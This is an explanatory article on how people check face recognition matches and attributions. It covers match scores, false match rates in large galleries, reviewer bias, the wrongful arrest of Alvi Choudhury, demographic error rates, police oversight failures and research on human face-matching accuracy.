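# How people check AI identifications and attributions of who did what

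## What does an AI system claim, and what is the human supposed to check?

Police forces, border agencies and shops use AI systems to identify people. Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with pictures of known people and returns the most similar ones. Other systems identify an act rather than a person, flagging an insurance claim as fraudulent or an essay as written by a chatbot. A person is usually supposed to look at such an output before anyone relies on it. *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, which White, Towler and colleagues submitted as evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, cites a British code of practice that calls for human intervention before any decision that harms an individual, and a similar promise by the Australian government.

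An identification is an output about which person an image, voice or record belongs to. An attribution is a claim that a particular person did a particular act, and it needs more than a correct identification. A police face search by itself produces a list of people who look like the person in the picture, which is weaker than either an identification or an attribution.

### Three kinds of comparison

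In a one-to-one comparison, the software reports whether two images show the same person, as an airport gate does with a traveller's face and passport photo. *Face Recognition* (2026), by Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards institute, describes how this works. A neural network turns each face into a string of numbers called a template. The software compares the two templates to produce a similarity score, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, so whether two faces count as a match depends partly on which errors the owner is willing to accept.

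A one-to-many search compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with every image in a database of known people, called the gallery. Police use these searches after a crime. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the number of these police searches at 252,798 in 2024, and the national police database holds more than 16.5 million facial records.

Live recognition is also a one-to-many search, which the software runs on everyone who walks past a camera. The gallery is a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts. The output is an alert to nearby officers, who decide on the spot whether to stop someone. A few British forces also let officers photograph a person in the street and search for them through a phone app. This is also a one-to-many search, though it may feel like checking an identity card.

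Someone checking a one-to-one result has a single question to answer. A search is harder to check because the person in the probe may not be in the gallery, in which case everyone on the list is a wrong match.

### One search, from camera to arrest

Suppose a shop camera in an American city films a man leaving with a jacket he has not paid for, and nobody in the shop knows his name. In a 2021 affidavit, Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defence lawyers on police face recognition, described the steps police take to identify someone in a case like this.

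The officer or analyst who runs the search sees the footage first. They choose a frame and, if their agency has access to several databases, which one to search. They may also edit the frame, sometimes drastically. Garvie lists analysts who pasted in another person's open eyes, mirrored half a face to make a whole one, or submitted a photo of a celebrity lookalike instead. The software cannot separate the added pixels from the real ones, so the template partly describes someone else's face. Someone who checks the result later can detect these changes only if they see the original frame.

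The software then scores the probe against the gallery and returns candidates in one of two modes, depending on a setting. In one mode, it returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, whatever their scores. In the other, it returns only candidates who score above a threshold, and there may be none. Operators can sometimes change the threshold. In Grother's sketch of a Clearview AI product, a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing, and the operator may then lower it to 42 and get two leads.

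The reviewer, who may be the same person who ran the search, sees a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity, often with scores and sometimes with each person's arrest history. The reviewer compares the probe with the candidates and decides whether any of them is the same person, a task that people do poorly with unfamiliar faces. Rank is a loose guide. New York police documents that Garvie cites show that police investigated and charged one person who ranked 319th on the list. A working group drawn largely from law enforcement recommends at least six months of supervised full-time training for reviewers and twelve months for forensic examiners, but when Garvie was writing, no US department was obliged to follow that recommendation.

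Some organisations add a second reviewer. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020) describes systems in government and industry where an algorithm and several members of staff judge the same faces in turn. The second reviewer sees the probe and the chosen candidate, and also decides whether they match. They may be shown the first reviewer's conclusion, but in blind verification they are not.

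The investigator receives a name, a photo and perhaps a score. Officially, this is an investigative lead, which may direct the inquiry but does not justify an arrest. A 2023 guide by Garvie, published by the NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, reproduces the warning on Michigan State Police reports that the result is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. New York's police have a similar rule. The investigator's job is therefore to look for evidence that the lead is false, such as an alibi or a tattoo that the man on camera lacks. According to Garvie, most agencies do not define how much of this work is enough.

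The investigator may then ask a witness, in this case the shop assistant. She sees the candidate's photo among photos of fillers, people the police know are innocent, and decides whether any of the photos shows the man she saw. She works from memory, whereas the reviewer had both pictures on a screen.

If the police want a warrant, a judge or magistrate reads the officer's sworn account and decides whether it amounts to probable cause. Most of the information is missing by then. The reviewer had a whole list of faces, the investigator had one, and the judge has a few sentences. As the NACDL guide points out, those sentences often leave out the face search altogether, and then the judge cannot ask about the other candidates.

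### From a face to an act

Even if the reviewer was right that the man in the frame is the man in the gallery photo, the police still have to show that he stole the jacket, and the similarity score is not evidence of that. They have to establish that the frame shows the thief and not another customer in a similar coat, and that the man didn't go back to the till and pay.

Training materials from the sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared face database call for independent investigation to determine whether a person in the search results committed the crime. The ACLU quotes them in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom Florida police arrested in 2024 after what he says was a false match.

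Different evidence counts against the identification and the attribution. A scar that appears in only one of the two pictures can disprove the identification. A till receipt showing that the person paid disproves the attribution but doesn't affect the identification. A solid alibi for the time of the theft disproves both, so it is worth looking for early. When an attribution starts from a claim form or a piece of writing, there is no face to compare, so the reviewer has to begin with evidence about the act.

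### What a "93 percent match" measures

A match score measures how similar two templates are, on a scale that the developer chose. Some systems show it as a percentage, some as a number up to 1,000, and some as a row of stars. Most people who read "93% match" on a screen will take it to mean a 93 percent chance that this is the man. The ACLU complaint uses 93 percent as its own example of this mistake.

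Grother illustrates the point with two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from the developer Idemia scores the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scores it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scores the pair at 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but not a match, because about one in 500 comparisons of different people score as high with that algorithm. NIST warns readers of its test results that scores are specific to each algorithm and can't be compared across algorithms.

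To turn the score into a probability, a person would need to know the scale, the probability that the thief is in the gallery, and how many people had an opportunity to score that high by accident. If the thief is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, whether the top score is 93 or 53. According to NIST, larger galleries tend to produce higher scores for the wrong people because they contain more people who look similar.

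*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate whether the person in a probe photo is enrolled in the gallery being searched. It uses the top candidate's other photos, which should also rank high if the candidate is the person in the probe, but should be scattered down the list if the two only look alike in one picture. The paper trains a classifier on those ranks. In tests with four face-matching programs, the method gave workable results on both mugshot-quality probes and blurred or low-resolution ones. It only works when the candidate has more than one photo in the gallery, as many people do, and a person still has to weigh the estimate it produces.

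### A small error rate in a large gallery

The false match rate (FMR) is the chance that a comparison of two different people reaches the threshold. One in a million is roughly what Apple claims for unlocking a phone by face, and for a stranger who picks up one phone it is a very good rate. A gallery search makes the same comparison millions of times. With 40 million images of people other than the thief:

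40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40 expected false candidates

Florida's database is about that size, with over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU complaint. If the thief is enrolled and the software finds him, he is one of about 41 candidates above the threshold, so a candidate picked at random has about a 2.4 percent chance of being him. If there is only a 50 percent chance that he is enrolled, that figure drops to about 1.2 percent.

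This is a simplified illustration. It assumes that every comparison is independent, that one false match rate holds for everybody, and that each image shows a different person. It also throws away the ranking. Grother gives the formula for the chance that a search for someone who is not enrolled returns at least one false candidate:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Here FPIR is the false positive identification rate and N is the number of people in the gallery. When N × FMR is far below 1, FPIR is approximately N × FMR. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. In the 40-million case the product is 40, which is the expected number of false candidates rather than a probability. The chance of at least one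 false candidate is practically 1.

An operator can reduce false candidates by raising the threshold, but more true matches then fall below it. With 40 million comparisons per search, the false match rate would have to be one in four billion to produce one expected false candidate per hundred searches. Some algorithms keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, so multiplying the false match rate by the number of comparisons overstates their errors. With a good photo, the right person also often scores well above everyone else. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people, and current algorithms return it in first place, with a high score, when they search with a picture of him taken in 2021.

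But very low resolution in surveillance footage can raise the scores of the wrong people, so a false match rate measured on clean portraits may not hold for a grainy frame. False match rates also differ between groups. In one NIST result that Grother shows, searches for East Asian women wrongly brought up another East Asian woman about 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. Algorithms have improved since then, so that figure is historical.

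The reviewer matters most when the system returns a fixed number of candidates, because someone has to be willing to answer "none of these". A system set to return eight faces will return eight whether or not the man is in the gallery. When he is not, Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100 percent.

### Telling skill from caution

Researchers measure how well people do this by showing them pairs of faces, some of the same person and some of different people. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of same-person pairs that the judge calls "same". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of different-person pairs that the judge calls "same".

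A false alert rate depends on what the false alerts are divided by. White and colleagues describe two reports on the Metropolitan Police's early live trials in London. The police divided the false alerts by everyone who had passed the camera and got 0.1 percent, while researchers at the University of Essex divided by the faces the software had flagged and got 80 percent. More recent figures are far better on either measure. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, which leaves ten false ones, or about 0.5 percent of alerts, and it gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 percent. None of these figures is a true positive rate, so nobody can tell from them how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

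For any one judge the two rates tend to move together. A person who says "same" readily will find more true matches and also accuse more innocent people. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements of this sort, separates that readiness from skill:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.841) is about 1 and z(0.159) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is zero for someone who guesses and rises as the judge gets better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, reflects how much evidence the judge demands before saying "same". It is zero for a judge with no leaning and positive for a cautious one. Both formulas use the approximation that impressions of likeness follow two bell curves of equal width.

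In this invented example, a reviewer judges 1,000 pairs of each kind. Her supervisor then lectures her about wrongful arrests, and she judges another 2,000 comparable pairs. The last row shows how her results could look if her skill had actually improved.

| | "Same" on 1,000 same-person pairs | "Same" on 1,000 different-person pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lecture | 841 | 159 | 2.0 | 0 |
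| After the lecture | 500 | 23 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| With greater skill | 933 | 67 | 3.0 | 0 |

The lecture cuts the reviewer's false positives by 86 percent, which would please a police chief who counted only those. But she now misses 500 true matches, up from 159, and her share of correct answers drops from 84 percent to 74. Her d′ is unchanged, which means she tells faces apart exactly as well as before.

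That tradeoff can still be worthwhile. If she checks a list of eight candidates that doesn't include the thief, and each comparison is independent and no harder than those in the test, she would wrongly accept at least one face about 75 percent of the time before the lecture and about 17 percent after it. Real lists are probably harder, because the software picks faces that resemble the probe.

### Four sources of a wrong "same"

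Something other than the two faces can also settle the comparison, and the usual terms for this overlap enough to cause confusion.

- **Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek and read evidence so that it fits what one already believes.
- **Automation bias** is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves in one's own judgement.
- **Contextual bias** is the influence of case information that has no bearing on the comparison.
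- **Suggestiveness** is a property of a procedure: the degree to which it points a judge or witness towards one answer.

In the stolen jacket example, the top candidate might be the wrong man, with a scar on his chin that the thief does not have. If the reviewer accepts him because the screen shows 93 percent, that is automation bias. If she accepts him because the screen shows two earlier arrests for shoplifting, that is contextual bias, since the arrests have no bearing on whether the faces match. If she decided at first glance that it was him and now blames bad lighting for the missing scar, that is confirmation bias, and hiding the score and the arrest record would not prevent it. If a detective then sends the shop assistant only this photo and asks whether he is the man, the procedure is suggestive even if she answers no. New York detectives did much the same in a sock theft, according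 to the NACDL guide. They texted the witness the possible match and asked whether this was the guy the witness knew from earlier visits to the store.

Sources use different terms for a reviewer's tendency to favour the algorithm's pick. Garvie calls it confirmation bias, while the ACLU complaint classes undue reliance on such output as automation bias. An experiment can distinguish the two by showing reviewers the same proposed answer and telling half of them that it came from software and half that it came from a colleague. If both groups favour the answer equally, they are swayed by seeing a proposed answer rather than by its coming from software.

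## How does the check fail in real investigations?

At least two people have to look at a British police face match before anyone acts on it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national police database. A trained operator compares the returned photos with the image being searched and, if one seems to show the same person, passes it to an investigating officer. The officer compares the pictures again and looks for other evidence. The match counts as intelligence, roughly what American forces call an investigative lead, and officers may not act on the match alone.

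There are three chances to catch a wrong match: the operator's comparison, the officer's comparison, and the search for other evidence. In Alvi Choudhury's case, none of the three caught the wrong match.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

*Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reconstructs the case from documents and Choudhury's account. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, adds some details, though Gould is writing for one side of a civil claim.

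Choudhury's photo entered the database in 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth. After someone attacked him on a night out, the police arrested him, released him with no further action, and kept his mugshot.

More than four years later, a camera in Milton Keynes filmed a suspect in a £3,000 burglary. Thames Valley Police searched the national database with a frame from the footage, and the software returned Choudhury's photo. Neither account gives his score or his place on the list.

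Officers then compared the pictures. Thames Valley Police say they based the arrest on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man on camera. Choudhury says the two had little in common besides curly hair. The suspect looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard. Gould thinks the officers saw two Asian men and didn't compare them more closely.

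The differences in beard and skin tone are weaker evidence than those in nose, mouth and age, because a man can shave and skin looks lighter or darker depending on the camera. But the age gap was probably harder to see on the officers' screen than in person. Choudhury was 26 when the police arrested him and about 21 in the mugshot. An officer comparing that mugshot with a suspect who looked 18 might not notice much wrong. To see the problem, the officer had to remember that the man in the photo was now five years older, or find a recent picture of him.

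Choudhury lives in Southampton, 100 miles from Milton Keynes, so Thames Valley Police asked the Hampshire force to arrest him. Hampshire officers arrived while he was working at home. He offered them evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they handcuffed him and took him into custody. He says officers at the station laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him. By his account, the Thames Valley officers who eventually came to interview him said they already knew he wasn't the suspect, because they had looked at the footage and his picture. The police released him at 2am, after nearly ten hours.

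The meetings should have cleared Choudhury. An alibi for part of a day is often weak, but the distance makes this one much stronger, because someone who was in a meeting in Southampton an hour before or after the burglary could hardly have committed it. The distance alone proves less, since burglars do travel, though Gould reasonably calls it a red flag. He also lists Choudhury's lack of convictions, but a clean record, like an arrest record, has no bearing on whether two faces match.

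### Whose error was it?

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but told the journalists that it came from the officers' own assessment of the pictures. The police also denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling influenced it.

Both explanations can be true, because they cover different steps. Nobody in Milton Keynes had any reason to think of Choudhury until the software picked his face out of about 19 million. That was the system's error, and it would not have harmed him by itself. The officers then made two errors of their own. They judged that the faces belonged to the same person, and they treated that judgement as enough for an arrest.

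The second error is easy to miss because a person's visual assessment sounds like corroboration, but the officers were comparing the same two faces that the software had compared. The software had picked Choudhury because he resembled the suspect, so an officer who noticed the resemblance learned very little. Corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a colleague who was in the meeting.

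It is also odd that the officers who came to interview him saw the mistake so quickly, since they were doing much the same task as the officers who had approved the match. They may have been better at it, had a newer photo, or found the mistake easier to see because they hadn't already approved the match. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is right.

The force apologised for the distress. An officer told Choudhury that he saw no need to pass the case on for "wider organisational learning", because the use of face recognition was already under review at a strategic level. Choudhury, who has now been arrested twice, sometimes needs security clearance for his work and has to answer questions about past arrests. The police also took a second mugshot, which he fears will lead to more false matches.

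### How often the software returns the wrong person

The database uses software from Cognitec, a German company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the software's error rates for different groups of people. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory, which used pictures that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 from 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It searched for these volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

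In 3,513 of the searches, the volunteer was in the gallery. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of them. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the gallery. How often the software returned a wrong face depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all searches | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
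| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The second column covers searches for people who were in the gallery, and the other columns cover searches for people who were not. The groups refer to the person in the probe image, and the wrong face usually belongs to the same group.

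Most press reports quote the row for 0.80, where about one search in 25 for an absent Asian person returned someone else, compared with one in 2,500 for a white person. The gap is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain. The white rate of 0.04 percent has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, which a single volunteer with a false match would produce. At 0.70, the Black rate is only about four times the white rate, though both are far higher than at 0.80.

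The rates also vary within each group. At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong face for 9.9 percent of Black women, 0.4 percent of Black men, 5.3 percent of Asian men and 0 percent of white men. It did so for 5.2 percent of people in their twenties and 0.1 percent of people over 41. Choudhury is a South Asian man in his twenties, so he belongs to two of the groups with high rates. Bias is therefore a plausible cause of his false match, but group rates can't show what caused an individual match.

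A false match puts the lookalike in the gallery at risk, since the police still don't know who the person in the probe is. The laboratory estimated who these lookalikes would be if the probes followed police arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, it estimated that 27 percent of the wrong people ranked first would be Asian men and 29 percent would be white men. In the arrest figures, Asian men made up about 7 percent of the three ethnic groups and white men about 69 percent.

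None of these percentages applies directly to police work. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, which the real database almost certainly does not. It was also about a hundredth of the size, and smaller galleries tend to produce fewer false matches. The test photos were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a frame from a shop camera may be far worse. Two of the volunteers were identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but the scores from comparing their photos fell within the usual range for two photos of one person, so a threshold alone could not have told them apart.

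### Raising the threshold, then lowering it

After the laboratory found these differences in 2024, the police raised the threshold on the national database, which reduced both false and correct matches. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates the announcement to November 2024 and says that police chiefs lowered the threshold again later that month, after "operational feedback". Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe this feedback as complaints from forces that they were getting fewer potential suspects.

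In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes more than nine tenths of the false matches and loses only 1.6 percentage points of the correct ones. But the forces may well have been right that they lost more correct matches than that. A blurred picture tends to score lower even against the right person, so a threshold that suits sharp photos can throw out many good matches from poor footage.

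A lower threshold leaves more of the checking to people. The Home Office says that at the police's operational setting, the software finds an enrolled person in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or below. The Home Office also says that police are confident in the existing safeguards, meaning the two visual reviews and the search for other evidence. The argument for tolerating a biased setting therefore depends on human checks that the laboratory didn't test. It measured only the algorithm and excluded anything that operators might do to correct bias from the scope of its work.

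The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says has settings with no significant difference between groups. That should reduce the unfairness, but officers would still have to reject wrong candidates from every group, and someone would still have to check Choudhury's alibi.

### What inspectors found in police forces

The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 to examine how forces handle these checks, and reported that November. Its press release for the report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, calls these searches a valuable tool when police use them properly, but says forces need to do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

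In the human check, the inspectors worry most about the investigator, the last person in the chain. Experienced investigators generally knew that they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones did not. According to Biometric Update, the less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search. Most of the training goes to the operators who run the database, so an operator may understand that a match is only a lead but send it to an investigator who treats it as conclusive.

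Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on facial recognition software, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to their report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. They could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch draws a harsher conclusion from the same report, that officers treat face recognition as bona fide evidence.

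A survey that the Home Office published alongside the inspection found similar problems. It went to people with access to the national database, and 779 of them answered (13 percent of those eligible). A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, although the Home Office had said in December 2025 that the police had reissued their training and guidance.

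Because 87 percent of users are missing from the results, the share among all users may not be a third. People interested in face recognition may have been more likely to answer, which would make the true share higher, but the reverse is also possible. The result is still worrying because database users get most of the training. If about 260 of them didn't know what a match counts for, the investigators who receive their results may well know less.

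Forces are also meant to audit 1 percent of their search records. LBC gives the results from the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Outcome of the audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, 12 could show that they had done the audit. Some of the 22 may have done it but not reported it.

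The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that Greater Manchester's police force had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who does what, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The two-person check depends on the operator and the investigator each knowing their part. If they don't, each can assume that the other has done the careful comparison.

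Inspectors also found that police could still search custody photos that forces should have deleted. Choudhury was in the gallery only because of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction. Deleting such photos would protect people in his position even if the later checks failed, but police would lose some future matches.

Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads the police chiefs' work on the database, replied that work on the recommendations was already under way. She repeated that the technology provides "investigative leads, not evidence" and that investigators must carry out further checks, which was already the rule when Thames Valley Police asked for Choudhury's arrest.

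### What a count of wrongful arrests leaves out

The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after face recognition errors by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. One of the nine is probably Christopher Gatlin, whom the article describes first. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit and took two years to clear his name. The ACLU, which represents Robert Dillon, counted 14 such arrests in April and at least 15 by June. Five new cases are unlikely to have come to light within a month, so the two organisations probably used different lists or definitions.

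A count of wrongful arrests also doesn't include other kinds of harm. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to flag customers as shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists describes how bad matches led staff to confront people, throw some of them out and, in one case, search an 11-year-old girl.

British officials have taken some comfort from the lack of known cases. In December 2025 the country's police and crime commissioners said there was "no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case" from the biased algorithm, although they put this down to luck. Choudhury's case became public soon afterwards. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that their use of the technology had never resulted in a wrongful arrest, but the force later paid damages to a Black man whom it had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after a face recognition error.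 The force's statement doesn't necessarily conflict with his case, because it also mentioned false alerts, which suggests that it was about live cameras, and the arrest may have followed another kind of search.

Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans by their live cameras, according to Biometric Update. Like the Metropolitan Police's early figure of 0.1 percent, that rate is a share of everyone scanned, so an officer can't tell from it what share of alerts are wrong. Thames Valley's live cameras had scanned about 100,000 faces and led to six arrests by the time of Wilding and Booth's article, but those numbers don't give any error rate.

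For searches after a crime, Britain at least has a total, which Biometric Update puts at more than 300,000 requests a year. A rough calculation shows how little the known cases reveal. Suppose that in half of those searches the person in the probe isn't in the database, and that the laboratory's overall false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 applies:

150,000 × 0.027 = 4,050

That would be about 4,000 searches a year in which the software shows an operator only the wrong people. Both assumptions are guesses, and with poor footage and a gallery of 19 million the real number could be very different. But it would almost certainly be much larger than the number of reported wrongful arrests.

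The few known cases are compatible with several explanations of that difference. Operators might reject nearly all the wrong faces, which would mean that the check works well and Choudhury was very unlucky. They might accept many wrong faces, with investigators then finding an alibi and dropping the lead before approaching the suspect. Police might also wrongly arrest many more people than the public hears about and release them without mentioning the software. Some innocent people may also have been convicted, in which case their arrests aren't counted as wrongful.

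To tell them apart, forces would have to record each wrong candidate the software returned and what the reviewer decided about it, which they mostly don't do. Biometric Update reports that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used these searches, and the inspectorate wants national requirements for such records by the end of 2027. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live cameras (Biometric Update, *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*).

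Better records would still miss undiscovered errors, because a file on a wrongly accepted match looks the same as a file on a correct one until something exposes the mistake. Finding out how many wrong matches reviewers accept requires testing them on pairs of faces for which the right answer is already known.

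## How well can people spot a wrong match?

Psychologists have run tests of this kind since the 1990s. In an early test, Bruce and colleagues (1999) showed people a photo of a young man with ten other photos and asked whether he was among them. The photos were sharp and full-face, taken within minutes of each other. People still got about 30 percent of the answers wrong, according to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). People in these tests see no score or verdict from software, so the results show how well they compare faces, not how far they trust a machine.

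### Why strangers are hard to match

Almost everyone is very good at recognising people they know, even in a bad photo. They have seen the face tired, tanned, laughing and from the side, so they have a good idea of how much it can change. With a stranger, the reviewer has only two photos and has to guess whether a difference between them means two different people or comes from the camera, the light or ageing. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, point out that people have only been able to compare photos of strangers for some 200 years, since the invention of photography. Any natural talent for it is probably a by-product of the ability to recognise acquaintances. So a reviewer who is good at recognising her friends can't conclude much from that about how well she will do with strangers.

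The average person is wrong 10 to 30 percent of the time when judging whether two photos show the same person, according to Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. The error rate depends heavily on the photos. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) compares two standard tests of this task, on which guessing would be right half the time. Untrained people were right 89.9 percent of the time on the Glasgow test, where both photos of a person come from a single session. They were right 66 percent of the time on the Kent test, which pairs a passport-style photo with a student ID photo taken an average of 8.8 months earlier or later.

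Individual scores vary widely around these averages. On the same test, some people are right every time and others barely do better than guessing. Carragher and colleagues also cite evidence that people get worse the longer they do the task and when they have to hurry.

### Passport staff and their candidate lists

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software searches existing passport photos and returns the eight most similar faces, and a staff member decides whether the applicant is among them. White and colleagues tested people on this task with real passport photos, a database of over a million images and the office's own software, an older Cognitec product. Half of the lists contained an earlier photo of the applicant, which for adults was almost ten years old on average.

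In the main experiment, each person judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each:

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of these" every time would have scored 50 percent, because the applicant was missing from half of the lists. That person would never catch a fraudster, so the comparison is a little unfair to the staff, who caught some. But the comparison shows how many wrong faces the staff picked.

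Long-serving passport staff were also no more accurate than newcomers. The staff checked about 60 lists a day and had worked at the office for eight years on average, but individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent. One likely reason experience didn't help is that staff seldom find out whether they were right. By one estimate, only about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent, and a fraud that gets through usually goes undetected.

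When the applicant was on the list, the examiners picked the wrong face about 20 percentage points less often than everyone else, but they wrongly answered "none of these" about as often. They also picked fewer faces from the lists that didn't contain the applicant. Avoiding wrong picks helps protect innocent people, though this result comes from only seven examiners.

### Examiners, super-recognisers and old algorithms

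Two later studies compared these specialists with super-recognisers, people who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces. In *When two fields collide*, Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021) warn that researchers define and select super-recognisers in different ways, so their studies may not be describing the same sort of person.

Phillips and colleagues (2018) used 20 pairs of photos chosen to be hard for untrained people and for earlier algorithms. Students averaged an error rate above 30 percent and the professional groups below 10 percent, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), by members of the research team. Face examiners and super-recognisers were both more accurate than fingerprint examiners, who compare patterns for a living but not faces.

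The study is best known for its algorithm results, which are now out of date. Of the four algorithms it tested, the oldest, from 2015, scored 68 percent, and the newest, from 2017, scored 96 percent, higher than the typical examiner. In *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*, Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023) gave the same 20 pairs to two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, and both scored 100 percent. Both systems could still make mistakes on other photos, but these 20 pairs of frontal photos are now too easy to show which of two good algorithms is better. The human results are less dated, since untrained people did about as badly in 2023 as in 2018.

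Towler and colleagues used a more realistic test, the annual proficiency test that European forensic institutes set for their own staff. It has 20 pairs of photos, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. Examiners could take up to two months and use their usual tools.

| Group | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
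| Super-recognisers | 37 | 88.0% |
| Open-source face recognition networks | 10 | 87.6% |
| Novices | 106 | 76.2% |

Accuracy here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen same-person pair a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Like d′, it measures skill separately from how readily someone says "same". The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and networks were not statistically significant. The networks were free research software and are now dated, so their score is a poor guide to current commercial systems. Of the 106 novices, 65 were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces, much like many of the investigators who receive a match.

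Examiners and super-recognisers reached similar scores, but examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. In a separate timed test, super-recognisers beat students after two seconds with a pair, while examiners beat them only when given 30 seconds. This fits with examiners' method of comparing one feature after another.

Super-recognisers and forensic examiners also made different mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of that kind. They answered "inconclusive" 9.1 percent of the time, against 0.3 percent for super-recognisers, and tended to do so on the pairs that super-recognisers got wrong. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found a similar difference in confidence. Police work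 alone doesn't seem to produce this caution, because the police super-recognisers in Towler and colleagues' sample were readier to say "same" than the civilian ones.

Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers, who are fast and rarely miss anyone, screen the results of database searches and pass likely matches on to examiners. They argue that further investigation can often eliminate the super-recognisers' false positives quickly. But someone has to do that investigation, and nobody in Thames Valley checked Alvi Choudhury's alibi before his arrest.

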